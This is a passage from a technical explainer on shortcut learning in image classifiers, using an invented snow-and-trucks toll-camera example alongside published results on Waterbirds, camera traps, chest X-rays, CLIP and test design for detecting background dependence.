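| Yes or no | 95% | 95% | 50% | 0% |
| Graded | 95% | 97% | 77% | 55% |
| Yes or no | 80% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Graded | 80% | 93% | 87% | 77% |

With graded evidence, the classifier fails on some trucks on dry road instead of all of them. This looks more like the results on Waterbirds, where a standard network got 60.0% on the worst group. The sharp tipping point also disappears. Even at 80% agreement, the classifier relies on snow when the shape is hard to see, and its accuracy drops three points once snow is unrelated to the label.

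### When shape is perfectly reliable

If the vehicle's shape always predicted the correct label, its log-odds would be infinite and the best rule would ignore the snow. But networks can still learn to rely on the snow, because training is gradual and favors some rules over others.

In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) showed this with pictures of cars and trucks. They placed a handwritten 0 above every car and a handwritten 1 above every truck. Either the digit or the vehicle was enough to solve the task almost perfectly, and one of their networks reached 95.4% accuracy on the vehicles alone. But all four network designs trained on the 50,000 combined pictures relied only on the digit. Swapping the vehicles at random had no effect on the networks' answers, while swapping the digits made the answers no better than guessing.

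The researchers call this simplicity bias, and they define simplicity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs. A feature is simple if a single threshold separates the two classes, and complex if the classes alternate in several bands along a line. In an artificial data set, the researchers combined a simple feature that allowed 95% accuracy with complex features that each allowed 100%. Small networks learned the complex features perfectly when the simple one was absent, but when it was present they relied on it exclusively and scored about 95% on the test, even after a search over training settings. This differs from the two-cue calculation, where the cue that prevailed, snow, was also the more accurate one, at 95% against 90% for shape.

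Other research suggests that the cause is the order in which networks learn patterns. *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reviews evidence that a simple linear classifier can account for most of a network's predictions early in training, and that the network learns more complex functions later. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) cites similar findings and adds that the bias toward simplicity can harm performance when one group is harder to learn, even if the groups are balanced and there is no obvious shortcut.

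How far this applies to snow is less certain. A white patch at the bottom of a picture is probably easier to detect than a cargo bed, but Shah and colleagues only hypothesize that spurious features are usually simple. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) points out that earlier demonstrations used partly artificial data sets because there was no general definition of a feature. Nobody can count the straight pieces needed to recognise a truck in a natural photograph.

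A classifier can also learn the snow because one of its measurements mixes the vehicle with its surroundings. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2020) describes a classifier with two measurements, one of only the core feature (here the vehicle) and one that adds the spurious feature (here the snow) to it. In training, either measurement alone always identifies the right label. A classifier trained to make the gap between classes as wide as possible uses both, so it becomes sensitive to the spurious feature even though it doesn't need it.

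### The fading gradient

A network that starts with the snow could learn the vehicle's shape later, but often does not, because its early success leaves little error for training to correct. Each training step changes the network's internal numbers in the direction that reduces the loss, called the negative gradient. For one picture, the negative gradient with respect to the score for the correct label is 1 − *p*, where *p* is again the probability of that label. A picture that the network already classifies correctly and confidently therefore has almost no influence on training.

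Suppose now that shape is perfectly reliable in the 1,000 toll pictures. At the start, *p* is 0.5 for every picture, so the total pull toward using shape is 1,000 × 0.5 = 500. Once the network gives snow its weight of ln 19, *p* is 0.95 on the 950 ordinary pictures and 0.05 on the 50 exceptions. The pull toward shape falls to 950 × 0.05 + 50 × 0.95 = 95, and half of this comes from the exceptions. If the network memorizes them, that half disappears too, and nothing limits the weight on snow, which can keep growing until the pull from the other 950 pictures has almost gone.

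Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues named this gradient starvation in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018). They analyzed a simplified network with one feature present in every example of a class and another, equally informative, in only a tenth of them. If training stops when the network is 99.99% confident on every example of the class, its confidence on an example with only the rarer feature is at most 72%. They also brightened photographs of dogs, darkened photographs of cats and trained a network on the result. It scored 100% on test pictures altered in the same way but 43.2% on the originals, below the 50% expected from guessing between two equally common animals.

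Every truck has a truck's shape, but only 95% of the trucks appear with snow, so frequency alone does not explain why the network learns the snow. The researchers' explanation for the cats and dogs is that a network has to recognise an animal from many small details, such as whiskers, each of which is much rarer than a change in brightness. The same may be true of wheels and cargo beds.

*Gradient Starvation* extends the analysis from frequent features to strong ones. It proves that when training couples two features, strengthening the stronger one can reduce the network's final response to the weaker one. The proof assumes two classes, two features and a very wide network that behaves almost linearly during training. The researchers also tested the explanation outside those assumptions, on the colored digits. When they penalized large output scores, which keeps the network from becoming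 too confident, test accuracy rose from 23.7% to 68.4%. The network still learned color but also learned shape. This supports the explanation, but the researchers used the test conditions to tune the penalty, so the improvement may be smaller when the shift is unknown.

### Memorizing the exceptions

Sagawa and colleagues argue that training favors the solution that requires the least memorizing, so large networks rely on the background and memorize the exceptions. In the toll set, a network that relies on snow has to memorize the 50 exceptions. A network that relies on shape, and identifies it correctly 90% of the time, has to memorize the rest, about 100 pictures.

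They make this precise for a linear classifier with many noise inputs, which it can use to memorize individual examples. Of all the solutions that fit the training set, training finds the one with the smallest weights, and each memorized example makes the weights larger. If the classifier uses the spurious feature, the squared size of its weights is at most a constant plus a term proportional to the number of exceptions. If it uses only the noisy core feature, the squared size grows at least in proportion to the number of training examples. So when exceptions are rare enough, using the spurious feature takes smaller weights, and training favors it. Their theorem guarantees an error rate of at least two thirds on the worst group, but it assumes extreme conditions, including no more than one exception in 2,001 examples.

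This argument depends on the core feature being noisy. If shape were perfectly reliable and equally easy to learn, a network using it would have nothing to memorize, and training would favor shape over snow. Simplicity bias and the fading gradient therefore better explain why networks neglect a perfect cue.

### A proof for a small network

A network can rely on a shortcut even when it never sees the same example twice, so memorization cannot be the whole explanation. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) analyzes this case. SGD is stochastic gradient descent, the standard procedure that updates a network after each small batch of examples. In the paper's model, an example is a list of *d* numbers, each +1 or −1. The label depends on whether the first two numbers differ (exclusive-or, or XOR), so neither number is informative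 alone. The third number, the shortcut, agrees with the label except in a share *λ* of examples, and the remaining numbers are noise.

They proved that a two-layer network learns the third number first, and exponentially fast. Its growth then suppresses the XOR signal. As *d* grows, accuracy at the end of training approaches 100% on examples that fit the shortcut and 0% on the exceptions. This happens even when the network has roughly as much data as it would need to learn XOR without the shortcut.

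The proof requires fresh examples in every batch, large batches, small starting weights and a small learning rate. Most importantly, the share of exceptions must shrink faster than 1/ln *d* as *d* grows. A toll set with a fixed 5% of exceptions does not meet this condition. In a simulation with *d* = 100 and 10% exceptions, the shortcut still suppressed the signal. With a large enough share of exceptions, some parts of the network learned XOR later in training, while others kept the shortcut.

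LaBonte and Muthukumar also analyze a simplified version with a single unit and a constant share *λ* of exceptions. Without the XOR signal, the pull of the shortcut settles at ln((1 − *λ*)/*λ*). For 5% exceptions this is ln 19, the same weight Bayes' rule gives to the snow. The signal can eventually overtake the shortcut, but by their formula this takes roughly three times as long with 1% exceptions as with 5%. They have not proved this for a full network.

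### Classifiers that model the whole picture

A different training objective might help if the problem is that a network can stop learning once it has found the snow. An ordinary classifier learns the probability of a label given a picture. A generative classifier learns the probability of a picture given each label, so it has to model the vehicle as well as the snow. It then uses Bayes' rule to find the label that best accounts for the picture. Li and colleagues tested this approach in 2025 on the five data sets in the table, where "familiar" means test data like the training data and "shifted" means the worst group, new conditions or both.

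| Data set and task | Ordinary, familiar | Ordinary, shifted | Generative, familiar | Generative, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds (bird type) | 88.8% | 32.2% | 96.8% | 79.4% |
| CelebA (blond hair or not) | 92.4% | 50.5% | 91.2% | 69.4% |
| Camelyon (tissue slides from a new hospital) | 95.2% | 78.3% | 98.3% | 90.8% |
| FMoW (satellite pictures) | 51.1% | 27.5% | 62.8% | 35.8% |
| CivilComments (online comments) | 90.6% | 53.3% | 79.8% | 61.4% |

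The generative classifiers did better under every shift. The researchers also measured the gradients on CivilComments. As the fading-gradient explanation predicts, the gradient from examples that fit the shortcut quickly vanished for the ordinary classifier but grew slightly over training for the generative one.

The size of the benefit varies, though. The gain is by far the largest on Waterbirds, but the worst group there remains 17 points below the familiar data. On CelebA, an ordinary network trained on equal numbers from each class reached 68.9%, almost the same as the generative classifier's 69.4%. On CivilComments, the generative classifier lost nearly 11 points on familiar data. Li and colleagues also say that running these classifiers currently takes an impractical amount of computation, especially for the image models, which have to process every picture repeatedly for each possible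 label.

Even a perfect generative model of the two yes-or-no cues would apply Bayes' rule and arrive at the same weights, ln 19 for snow and ln 9 for shape, so it would also get every truck on dry road wrong. The generative approach can help when an ordinary network neglects the core feature even though that feature is more consistent than the shortcut. In an artificial test with an almost noiseless core feature, Li and colleagues found that a simple generative method put almost no weight on the shortcut after only 16 examples. When they made the core feature four times as variable, the generative method did worse than the ordinary one on both familiar and shifted data.

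### More pictures or a larger network

Collecting more pictures in the same way does not change the two-cue calculation. A million pictures from the same depot and town would still show snow behind 95% of the trucks, and the weights would still be 2.94 for snow and 2.20 for shape. The larger set would only give a more precise estimate of a correlation that does not hold on the road. A better camera could help more. If it raised the reliability of perceived shape from 90% to 97%, the weight of shape would be about 3.48, and the network would follow shape when the two cues disagree.

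More data can help when shape is already reliable and the collection includes exceptions. In the artificial test with an almost noiseless core feature, the ordinary method relied heavily on the shortcut until it had thousands of examples. A million toll pictures would contain 50,000 exceptions, which are much harder to memorize than 50. But if the contractor photographs every truck in snow and every car on dry road, the collection will have no exceptions, however large it is. The 50,000 stacked pictures of digits and vehicles also had no exceptions.

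Larger networks do not reliably help either. Li and colleagues tried ordinary networks with 50 to 152 layers on Waterbirds and found no improvement. Sagawa and colleagues found poor worst-group accuracy at every size with the standard objective. When they gave the rare groups extra weight in the loss, larger networks did better on average but worse on the rare groups. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy was 74.4% for the smallest network and below 40% for networks large enough to fit every training example.

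They got a better result by keeping equal numbers of pictures from all four groups, which left 3.4% of the CelebA training set. A large network trained on this subset reached 84.9% accuracy on the worst group. With the groups balanced, larger networks improved both average and worst-group accuracy. The equivalent toll set would have 25 pictures from each group, 100 in all. Snow would then appear behind half the trucks and half the cars, so its log-odds weight would be ln 1, or zero.

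## How strongly do other image classifiers depend on the background?

When researchers change the background or the collection site, image classifiers typically lose 5 to 22 percentage points of accuracy. The losses can be much larger for individual classes and for backgrounds chosen to mislead. In the worst medical case, where the source of an X-ray revealed the diagnosis, the researchers concluded that most of the classifier's performance came from shortcuts.

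### Swapping the backgrounds of photographs

*Noise or Signal* (Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues, 2020) describes the best-known background-swap experiment. The researchers sorted part of ImageNet, the collection of labeled photographs most often used to compare classifiers, into nine broad classes such as dogs, insects and vehicles. They used a program to cut the main object out of each picture, then pasted it onto a background from another picture.

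Pasting leaves rough edges, which can confuse a network whatever the background is. To allow for this, the researchers compared two sets of pasted pictures. In one, each object had a background from its own class, such as a dog on the lawn from a different dog photograph. In the other, the background came from a random class. Ten networks scored lower on the second set. The five trained on all of ImageNet dropped 6 to 14 points, and the five trained only on the nine classes dropped 13 to 22. The researchers could not fully explain the difference. Training on finer classes reduced the drop by about two points, and going from a quarter of the original number of pictures to four times that number hardly changed it.

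The table compares two networks of the same design, one trained on ordinary pictures and the other on pasted pictures whose random backgrounds carry no information about the label.

| Test pictures | Trained on ordinary pictures | Trained on random backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 86.0% | 73.2% |
| Background from the same class | 73.8% | 71.3% |
| Background from a random class | 53.6% | 71.5% |
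| Background always from one particular wrong class | 48.8% | 71.1% |
| Background alone | 40.5% | 14.6% |

The ordinary network classified 40.5% of pictures correctly from the background alone, compared with 11% for guessing. The other network's accuracy barely changed with the background, but it scored 13 points lower on untouched pictures. Xiao and colleagues describe this drop as a trade-off for its robustness, but most of it probably comes from training on cut-outs. A third network, trained on pasted pictures whose backgrounds did match the class, scored only 75.0% on the untouched ones. Training on cut-outs therefore accounts for about 11 of the 13 points, and the missing background information for about two.

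The researchers also searched for the most misleading backgrounds. For 87.5% of the objects, they found at least one background that caused a network to assign the object to the background's class. This is a worst-case figure, not an error rate, because one successful background is enough for an object to count as fooled. Some backgrounds misled the network on many objects, though. One background, from a picture in the insect class, caused the network to classify 52% of the non-insect objects as insects.

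On unedited pictures, the background helps far more often than it hurts. The ordinary network classified about 35% of the pictures correctly with their original background but failed when the object was pasted onto a random one. The original background caused errors in only about 3%. The 35% is probably too high because the pasting itself causes some of the failures, but the imbalance explains why a developer who tests only on ordinary pictures has little reason to discourage the use of backgrounds.

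### Cameras in new places

Camera traps provide a more natural version of the experiment. These fixed cameras take pictures when an animal's movement or heat triggers them, so the background at each site stays almost the same. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) used 57,868 pictures from 20 sites in the American Southwest, covering 15 classes of animal. They kept to one region so that the species would be the same at every site. They trained a network on pictures from ten sites, then tested it on pictures taken at those sites on other days and on pictures from nine new sites.

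| What the network received | Error at familiar sites | Error at new sites |
|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | 19.1% | 41.0% |
| Picture cropped to the animal | 8.1% | 19.6% |
| Cropped, using the most confident frame of a burst | 7.1% | 15.8% |

With whole pictures, the error rate was 22 percentage points higher at new sites than at familiar ones. Cropping reduced the gap to 11 points, which suggests that the surroundings caused a good part of it. But cropping also makes a small or distant animal easier to recognize, so the reduction does not measure the effect of the background precisely. Relative to the error rate at familiar sites, the increase was larger with cropping (140%) than without it (115%).

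The remaining gap has several possible causes. A crop still contains some vegetation, and the sites differ in lighting, camera angle and camera type. Some cameras used infrared at night and others a white flash. Beery and colleagues checked whether the new sites had a different mix of animals and found that the overall mix was similar. A toll operator who installs a camera at a second plaza would face the same combination of changes, and a test at the first plaza would not reveal them.

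Beery, Morris and Yang (2019), in *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review*, report that accuracy can also collapse in a new part of the world because both the backgrounds and the species change. Researchers are still working on this problem. *WildIng* (2026) evaluates a model on the same Southwestern collection and on pictures from the African savanna.

### X-rays that reveal their hospital

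Like the background of a photograph, an X-ray contains many traces of where and how it was taken. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) studied 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, but in only 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% from Indiana.

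A pneumonia classifier's AUC is the probability that it gives a higher score to a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia than to a randomly chosen one without. It is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect classifier. A network trained on X-rays from Mount Sinai and NIH had an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from those two hospitals and 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana.

A rule that ignored the lungs and gave every Mount Sinai picture a higher score than every NIH picture reached 0.861. The counts in the full collection show why. Mount Sinai supplied 91.5% of the pneumonia cases in the two collections, and the NIH supplied 79.9% of the pictures without pneumonia. For a rule with only two possible scores, counting ties as half, the AUC is the average of these shares:

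AUC = (0.915 + 0.799) / 2 ≈ 0.86

The hospital rule gives every picture from the same hospital the same score, so it is useless within one hospital. Within a single hospital, the network's AUC was 0.805 for Mount Sinai and 0.733 for the NIH. The 0.931 therefore overstated how well the network classified lungs, even in New York, and the drop to 0.815 does not mean that it classified them much worse in Indiana.

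These figures show that the network could have improved its predictions by using the hospital as a shortcut, but not that it did so. The researchers then trained a network to name the hospital, and it was correct for more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH pictures. Heatmaps highlighted the metal tokens that technicians place in the picture to mark the patient's left or right side. But the network did not need the tokens, because most regions of an NIH picture were each enough to identify the hospital.

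They also drew five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every set, 5% of the patients had pneumonia, but the sets differed in how those cases were split between the hospitals.

| Rate at Mount Sinai | Rate at the NIH | AUC, same two hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
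| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

This is the strongest evidence in the study because the researchers controlled the link between hospital and disease. As they strengthened that link in either direction, scores rose at the hospitals that supplied the training pictures and fell in Indiana. The Indiana scores are imprecise because only 39 of the pictures from there showed pneumonia, but classifiers trained on any of the four unbalanced sets scored lower there than the one trained on the balanced set.

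Collecting all the pictures at one hospital would not necessarily remove the problem. A network separated Mount Sinai's emergency patients from its ward patients without error, partly because the departments used scanners from different manufacturers. Among patients who had portable X-rays, 41.1% of ward patients had pneumonia, compared with 32.8% of emergency patients.

### COVID-19 and the letters in the corner

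DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, examined an even more extreme selection error. Several early COVID-19 classifiers were trained on X-rays with the disease from one source and X-rays without it from another, as if every truck had been photographed in snow and every car on dry road. They recreated such a data set from 408 positive pictures, many of them cropped from scientific publications, and 112,120 NIH pictures without the disease. They report that a network trained on it lost half its predictive performance when tested on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain.

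Further tests ruled out some other explanations. The problem persisted with simpler networks, and also when Spanish X-rays were counted as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19. A network trained on the Spanish X-rays, where both classes came from the same region, also did well on similar X-rays and poorly on the other data set.

Heatmaps suggested that the network was using the letters that mark left and right, the edges of the picture and the position of the shoulders. The researchers tested this by editing the X-rays. Swapping the letters between one positive and one negative X-ray divided the odds of COVID-19 by about 280 for the positive one (a log-odds change of −5.63) and multiplied them by about a million for the negative one (+13.85). Of 1,000 swaps of random patches of the same size, none had a stronger effect on the positive X-ray and four had a stronger effect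 on the negative one. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top of the picture multiplied the odds by about 700.

Each edit involved only one or two pictures, so these numbers show that the network could use a marker, but not that it always relied on one this heavily. The researchers also found that some shortcuts, such as the patient's position, worked in both data sets. These shortcuts would have raised the score in Spain too, so the researchers concluded that only a minority of the performance came from signs of disease.

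The same type of failure can occur with images other than X-rays. Li and colleagues trained on tissue slides from three hospitals and tested on slides from a fourth. Differences in staining are one possible reason the ordinary classifier did worse at the new hospital.

### Models trained on pictures and captions

Many newer classifiers learn from captions instead of a fixed list of labels. CLIP models, the best known, classify a picture by finding the description that fits it best. They train on hundreds of millions of captioned pictures, with far more backgrounds than ImageNet contains, but they still depend on the background. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) reports that a CLIP model recognized 88.3% of the waterbirds in the Waterbirds set when they were shown over water and 70.1% of the same birds over land.

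In 2024, researchers published CounterAnimal, a test specifically for CLIP models. *SwordBench* (2026) describes it as a set of photographs of 45 kinds of animal, grouped by whether the background is common or uncommon for the animal, such as a polar bear on grass for an uncommon one. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) found that every CLIP model from the original test did more than 5 points worse on the uncommon backgrounds.

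Researchers dispute how much of this gap is due to the background. The images are real photographs, so they have no rough edges, but the two halves of the set can differ in other ways. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* isolated the object before classification, and the gaps for two of the models stayed almost the same, at around 10 and 6 points, which would be surprising if the background had caused them. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) attributes the drop mainly to changes in viewpoint and size and to confusion between similar species. These objections weaken CounterAnimal as a measure of background dependence, but they do not show that CLIP ignores backgrounds, because the waterbird result compares the same birds on different backgrounds.

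CLIP may still be an improvement. *From What to How* (2025) finds it more robust to spurious correlations than linear classifiers. However, CLIP does worse with ambiguous words, such as "crane" for the bird or the machine, and with text inside pictures.

In *How Far Is Too Far?*, the broadest recent measurement, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) tested 35 models, including CLIP. They made 1,137 backgrounds by removing the object from ImageNet pictures and filling the gap, then pasted in objects that were progressively less related to the scene. They measured relatedness by comparing the internal weights that ten trained classifiers use for each class. By this measure, a hen is close to other birds and far from a television. Accuracy fell by 9 to 19 points from the most related pairs to the least related, and every model followed the trend.

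However, nature scenes caused most of the decline, and some scenes with human surroundings had the opposite effect, making unrelated objects easier to recognize. The steady decline also disappeared when the researchers measured distance with a dictionary of word meanings. The decline therefore reflects how classifiers arrange their classes, and a developer cannot predict it just by judging how odd a scene looks.

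Bersch and colleagues also examined one model that divides each picture into patches and combines them into a final answer. In some of its errors, many patches indicated the correct object but the final answer was wrong. The correct class was among the model's top five answers in 98.7% of these cases. A correction rule based on this pattern raised accuracy by 5.7 points, but the researchers measured this gain on the same pictures they had used to choose the rule. At least part of the dependence on background therefore seems to arise after the model has detected the object.

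Averages also hide large differences between classes. In selected examples from *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022), researchers added noise only to background features. On one group of loggerhead turtle pictures, a standard network's accuracy fell from 96.9% to 23.1% and a CLIP model's from 84.6% to 30.8%. Classes with few training pictures may be especially vulnerable, because those pictures often share a setting. *Shortcut-Resistant CAM Distillation for Long-Tailed Recognition* (Wan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes a heatmap for a speedboat, a rare class in the training set, that highlights the ocean. This evidence is weaker than a background swap because it consists of heatmaps and assumes that a network trained on balanced classes uses the right parts of the picture.

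Large vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures in ordinary language, also have this problem. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tests 15 of them on 124 spurious patterns and finds that even the best at the time frequently relied on them. Further training on artificial examples helped with patterns the models had not seen before but lowered their overall performance. The test predates the models released in 2026, so it does not show how strongly those depend on context.

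### When the background is good evidence

Removing the background can also make a classifier less accurate. When Bersch and colleagues placed objects on plain black, plain white or random noise, accuracy fell by about 12 to 16 points compared with the original pictures. As with the blacked-out radar pictures, part of this loss may occur because cut-outs look unfamiliar. But the background clearly contains information about the object, since the six main models in the study named the missing object correctly in 13.3% of pictures that showed only the background. Many of their wrong answers were closely related classes.

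People use context as well. Xiao and colleagues note that context may be necessary when an object is blurred or distorted. Biologists who cannot identify an animal in one camera-trap frame look at the frames before and after it. Beery and colleagues' network also made fewer errors at new sites when it could use a whole burst of frames.

Whether a classifier should rely on the background depends first on how strongly the background is linked to the type of object where the classifier will work. Suppose, with invented figures, that snow lies behind 60% of the trucks and 40% of the cars on the operator's road. The correct weight for snow is then ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. If a truck's shape has its earlier weight of 2.20, snow can never outweigh the shape of a recognizable vehicle, but it can improve the guess when spray hides the vehicle completely. The contractor's pictures would teach the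 network a weight of 2.94 for snow, which would outweigh the shape whenever the two disagree. The error is giving snow too much weight, though a weight of zero would also waste some information.

A classifier that relies on a stable link between the background and the label may still provide no new information. Zech and colleagues give the example of pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, which doctors often treat by inserting a tube into the chest. A classifier could learn to detect the tube and score well at every hospital that uses this treatment, but in an emergency department it might miss the untreated patients, whom doctors need it to find.

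The consequences of errors on the exceptions also matter. Even with the correct weight of 0.41, the toll camera would overcharge more drivers of hard-to-see cars in snow than on dry road. An operator might accept this if a person checks uncertain cases before sending a bill. But in a wildlife survey that has to detect animals outside their usual habitat, a classifier that uses habitat to identify them would hide the sightings the biologists are looking for.

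## Why do ordinary tests miss it, and what finds it?

A test set held out at random has the same link between snow and trucks as the collection it comes from. In the toll example, only about 10 of the 200 test pictures break the pattern, and about 5 of those show trucks on dry road. A classifier can get all 10 wrong and still score 95%.

As with the snow rule, the skew can make the worse classifier look better. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained networks to tell dogs from cats on three versions of the same photographs. A translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dog photographs and 20% of the cat photographs in the skewed version, on half of each in the balanced version, and on none in the third. When each network was tested on pictures like those it was trained on, the one trained on the skewed version had the highest AUC, at 0.92, compared with 0.89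 for the balanced version and 0.90 for the version without a watermark. On balanced test pictures, its AUC fell to 0.79, while the AUC of the network trained on balanced pictures stayed at 0.89.

The effect can be much larger. In *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models* (2025), researchers added a cough to every speech recording labeled "happy" and no others. The AUC for "happy" rose from 0.761 to 0.943, although the classifier had probably learned to detect coughs more than happiness.

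### How many exceptions a test needs

Counting the five trucks on dry road separately would expose the pure snow rule at once, because it gets all five wrong. Clearing a classifier of suspicion takes far more pictures. Suppose its true error rate on trucks on dry road is *e*, and the test contains *n* independent pictures of them. The chance that it gets all *n* right is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. The upper bound at 95% confidence is the error rate at which such a perfect result would occur only 5% of the time:

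(1 − *e*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *e* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For *n* = 5, the fifth root of 0.05 is 0.549, so the bound is 45%. For *n* = 300, the root is 0.990 and the bound is just under 1%.

| Trucks on dry road, all classified correctly | Upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

For large *n* the bound is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If the classifier gets one of the five wrong, the bound rises to 66%.

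Suppose a test set has 200 images, five of which show trucks on dry road. A classifier that fails on 40% of such trucks and gets everything else right would have an expected overall score of 99%. It would classify all five trucks correctly about 8% of the time (0.6⁵), so even a developer who checked that group separately could miss the problem.

Trucks on dry road make up 2.5% of the collection, so a random test needs about 12,000 pictures to include 300 of these exceptions. Deliberately photographing 300 trucks on dry roads takes much less work. They have to be different trucks, since 300 frames of one truck provide little more information than a single picture. Even then, the bound holds only for trucks and conditions like those in the test.

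The shortage also affects choices developers make before the final test, when they usually compare versions of a network on a validation set, another part of the collection kept out of training. Delzer and Bender deliberately left the skew in their validation sets and found that having too few pictures from the rare groups made the choice of network and settings unreliable. They point out that researchers proposing new corrections often tune them on validation sets with plenty of rare-group pictures, and so overestimate how well the corrections would work in practice.

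### Tests that break the link

Stronger tests change the relation between vehicle and background, or measure accuracy separately for each combination of the two. The table shows the results of some of these tests for the snow rule and for the imaginary classifier that uses only shape and is 93% accurate in every group. The figures are invented, like the rest of the toll example.

| Test | Snow rule | Shape classifier |
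|---|---|---|
| Random held-out test | 95% | 93% |
| Worst of the four groups | 0% | 93% |
| Same test pictures with snow and dry road exchanged | 5% | 93% |
| Trial in July, half the traffic trucks | 50% | 93% |

The simplest method is to measure accuracy by group, which requires labeling each test picture by background as well as by vehicle. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (Chen, Li and Peng, 2026) reports this comparison for a classifier built on CLIP and the Waterbirds pictures, which correctly classified 98% of landbirds on land and 48% of waterbirds on land. The comparison shows where a classifier fails, but not why. If it fails on trucks on dry road, for example, the cause might be that they are farther from the camera than trucks in snow. The method also depends on someone thinking to check for snow, because a developer who sorts the pictures by time of day instead will see nothing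 unusual.

Developers can hold out whole sites, cameras or seasons without first identifying the cue. As in the camera-trap study, they put all the pictures from a given camera in either the training set or the test set, so the classifier can't score better on the test by having memorized the view from that camera.

Sutter, Sulia and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning Detection of Road Surface Conditions*, did this with roadside cameras in New York State. The state's transportation department has about 2,400 cameras and wants to know which roads need plowing, so snow is a core feature and the fixed scenery around each road is the background. The researchers labeled 21,653 pictures from 45 cameras, divided the cameras into six sets, and used each set once as the test. Their system combined a neural network's output for each picture with a short-range weather forecast to sort road conditions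 into five classes, such as dry, wet and snow. It correctly classified 81.5% of pictures from cameras left out of its training.

That figure does not measure how well the network reads pictures, because the pictures alone gave 68.1%. The forecast added about 12 points, and averaging several models added the rest. The researchers also compared the two ways of splitting the data, using validation pictures:

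| Split | Pictures alone | Pictures and weather |
|---|---|---|
| Random, with every camera also in training | 80.8% | 86.8% |
| Whole cameras held out | 69.1% | 80.7% |

The random split overstated the accuracy on new cameras by nearly 12 points for pictures alone and by 6 points when the forecast was added. When the researchers removed half of the cameras from the data, accuracy fell by about 3 points when whole cameras were held out for testing, but by only 0.1 point with the random split. A developer who used the random split to plan the labeling budget would conclude that pictures from more cameras were not worth collecting.

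A drop in accuracy at new sites doesn't prove that the classifier uses a shortcut, since the new cameras may have worse views. In this study, accuracy was 85.5% at the cameras with better views and 74.1% at those with poorer ones. The test also covers only the kind of change that the split creates. In each of the six sets, 70 to 90% of the pictures were taken in January or February, so the 81.5% result is weak evidence about accuracy in July. The more than 20,000 pictures came from only 45 cameras, so the evidence about new cameras is weaker than the picture count suggests.

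The toll contractor's collection could hardly support such a test. The trucks were mostly at the depot and the cars mostly in the town, so holding out either place would leave very few training examples of one class. Even ten snowy depots and ten dry towns would not help much, because the places held out would repeat the pattern. The test works when each site or season contains both classes, in proportions that vary from one site or season to the next.

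Training a new network on the backgrounds alone tests the picture collection rather than the original classifier. The developer erases the vehicle from every picture, trains the network on the results, and checks it on held-out pictures with the vehicle erased in the same way. If the background contains no information about the label, accuracy should be close to the 50% expected from guessing, but on the toll pictures it would be about 95%.

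This result shows that a shortcut is available, and a developer can get this warning before building the real classifier. It does not show that the real classifier uses the shortcut, since the result would be the same whether the operator later installed the snow rule or the shape classifier. A truck-shaped hole still shows a truck, so the developer should cover each vehicle with a rectangle that has the same size and position in every image, and cover its shadow too. A score near 50% is reassuring only about the background, because covering the vehicle also hides any snow on its roof or road salt on its doors.

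Replacing the background while keeping the vehicle tests the classifier directly. Since the vehicle is the same in both versions, a changed answer must come from the new background or from the editing. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) uses such edits to calculate a spurious score. The test starts with pictures that lack the cue and that the classifier does not assign to the linked class. The score is the share that switch to that class when the cue is added. For the toll camera, one would put snow behind cars that it had labeled correctly on dry road and count how many it then labeled as trucks. The snow rule would score 100% and the shape classifier 0%.

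The rough edges left by pasting can also change a classifier's answer, so the background-swap experiments on ImageNet compared two sets of pasted pictures. A swap also tests only the cues that someone chose to swap. If the contractor photographed trucks from a bridge and cars from the roadside, swapping snow for asphalt would not test whether the classifier relies on camera angle.

A trial in the place of use catches failures whatever their cause. The operator runs the camera at the toll plaza without sending bills, while people or a separate sensor record what each vehicle in a random sample really was. The random sample is necessary because drivers of undercharged trucks are unlikely to complain. At a busy plaza, 300 trucks might pass on dry road in a day. But a dry week provides no evidence about cars in snow, and a trial that covers the rare conditions may have to last a year. A trial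 also shows little about why an error occurred. Sutter and colleagues had not reached this stage and list use by the department as future work.

### What heat maps can miss

Most of these tests need a suspect. Developers often hope that an explanation method will supply one, usually in the form of a heat map. Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, divide the methods into two families. Gradient methods calculate how quickly the score for a label changes when a pixel changes slightly:

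importance of pixel *i* = |∂(score) / ∂*x*ᵢ|

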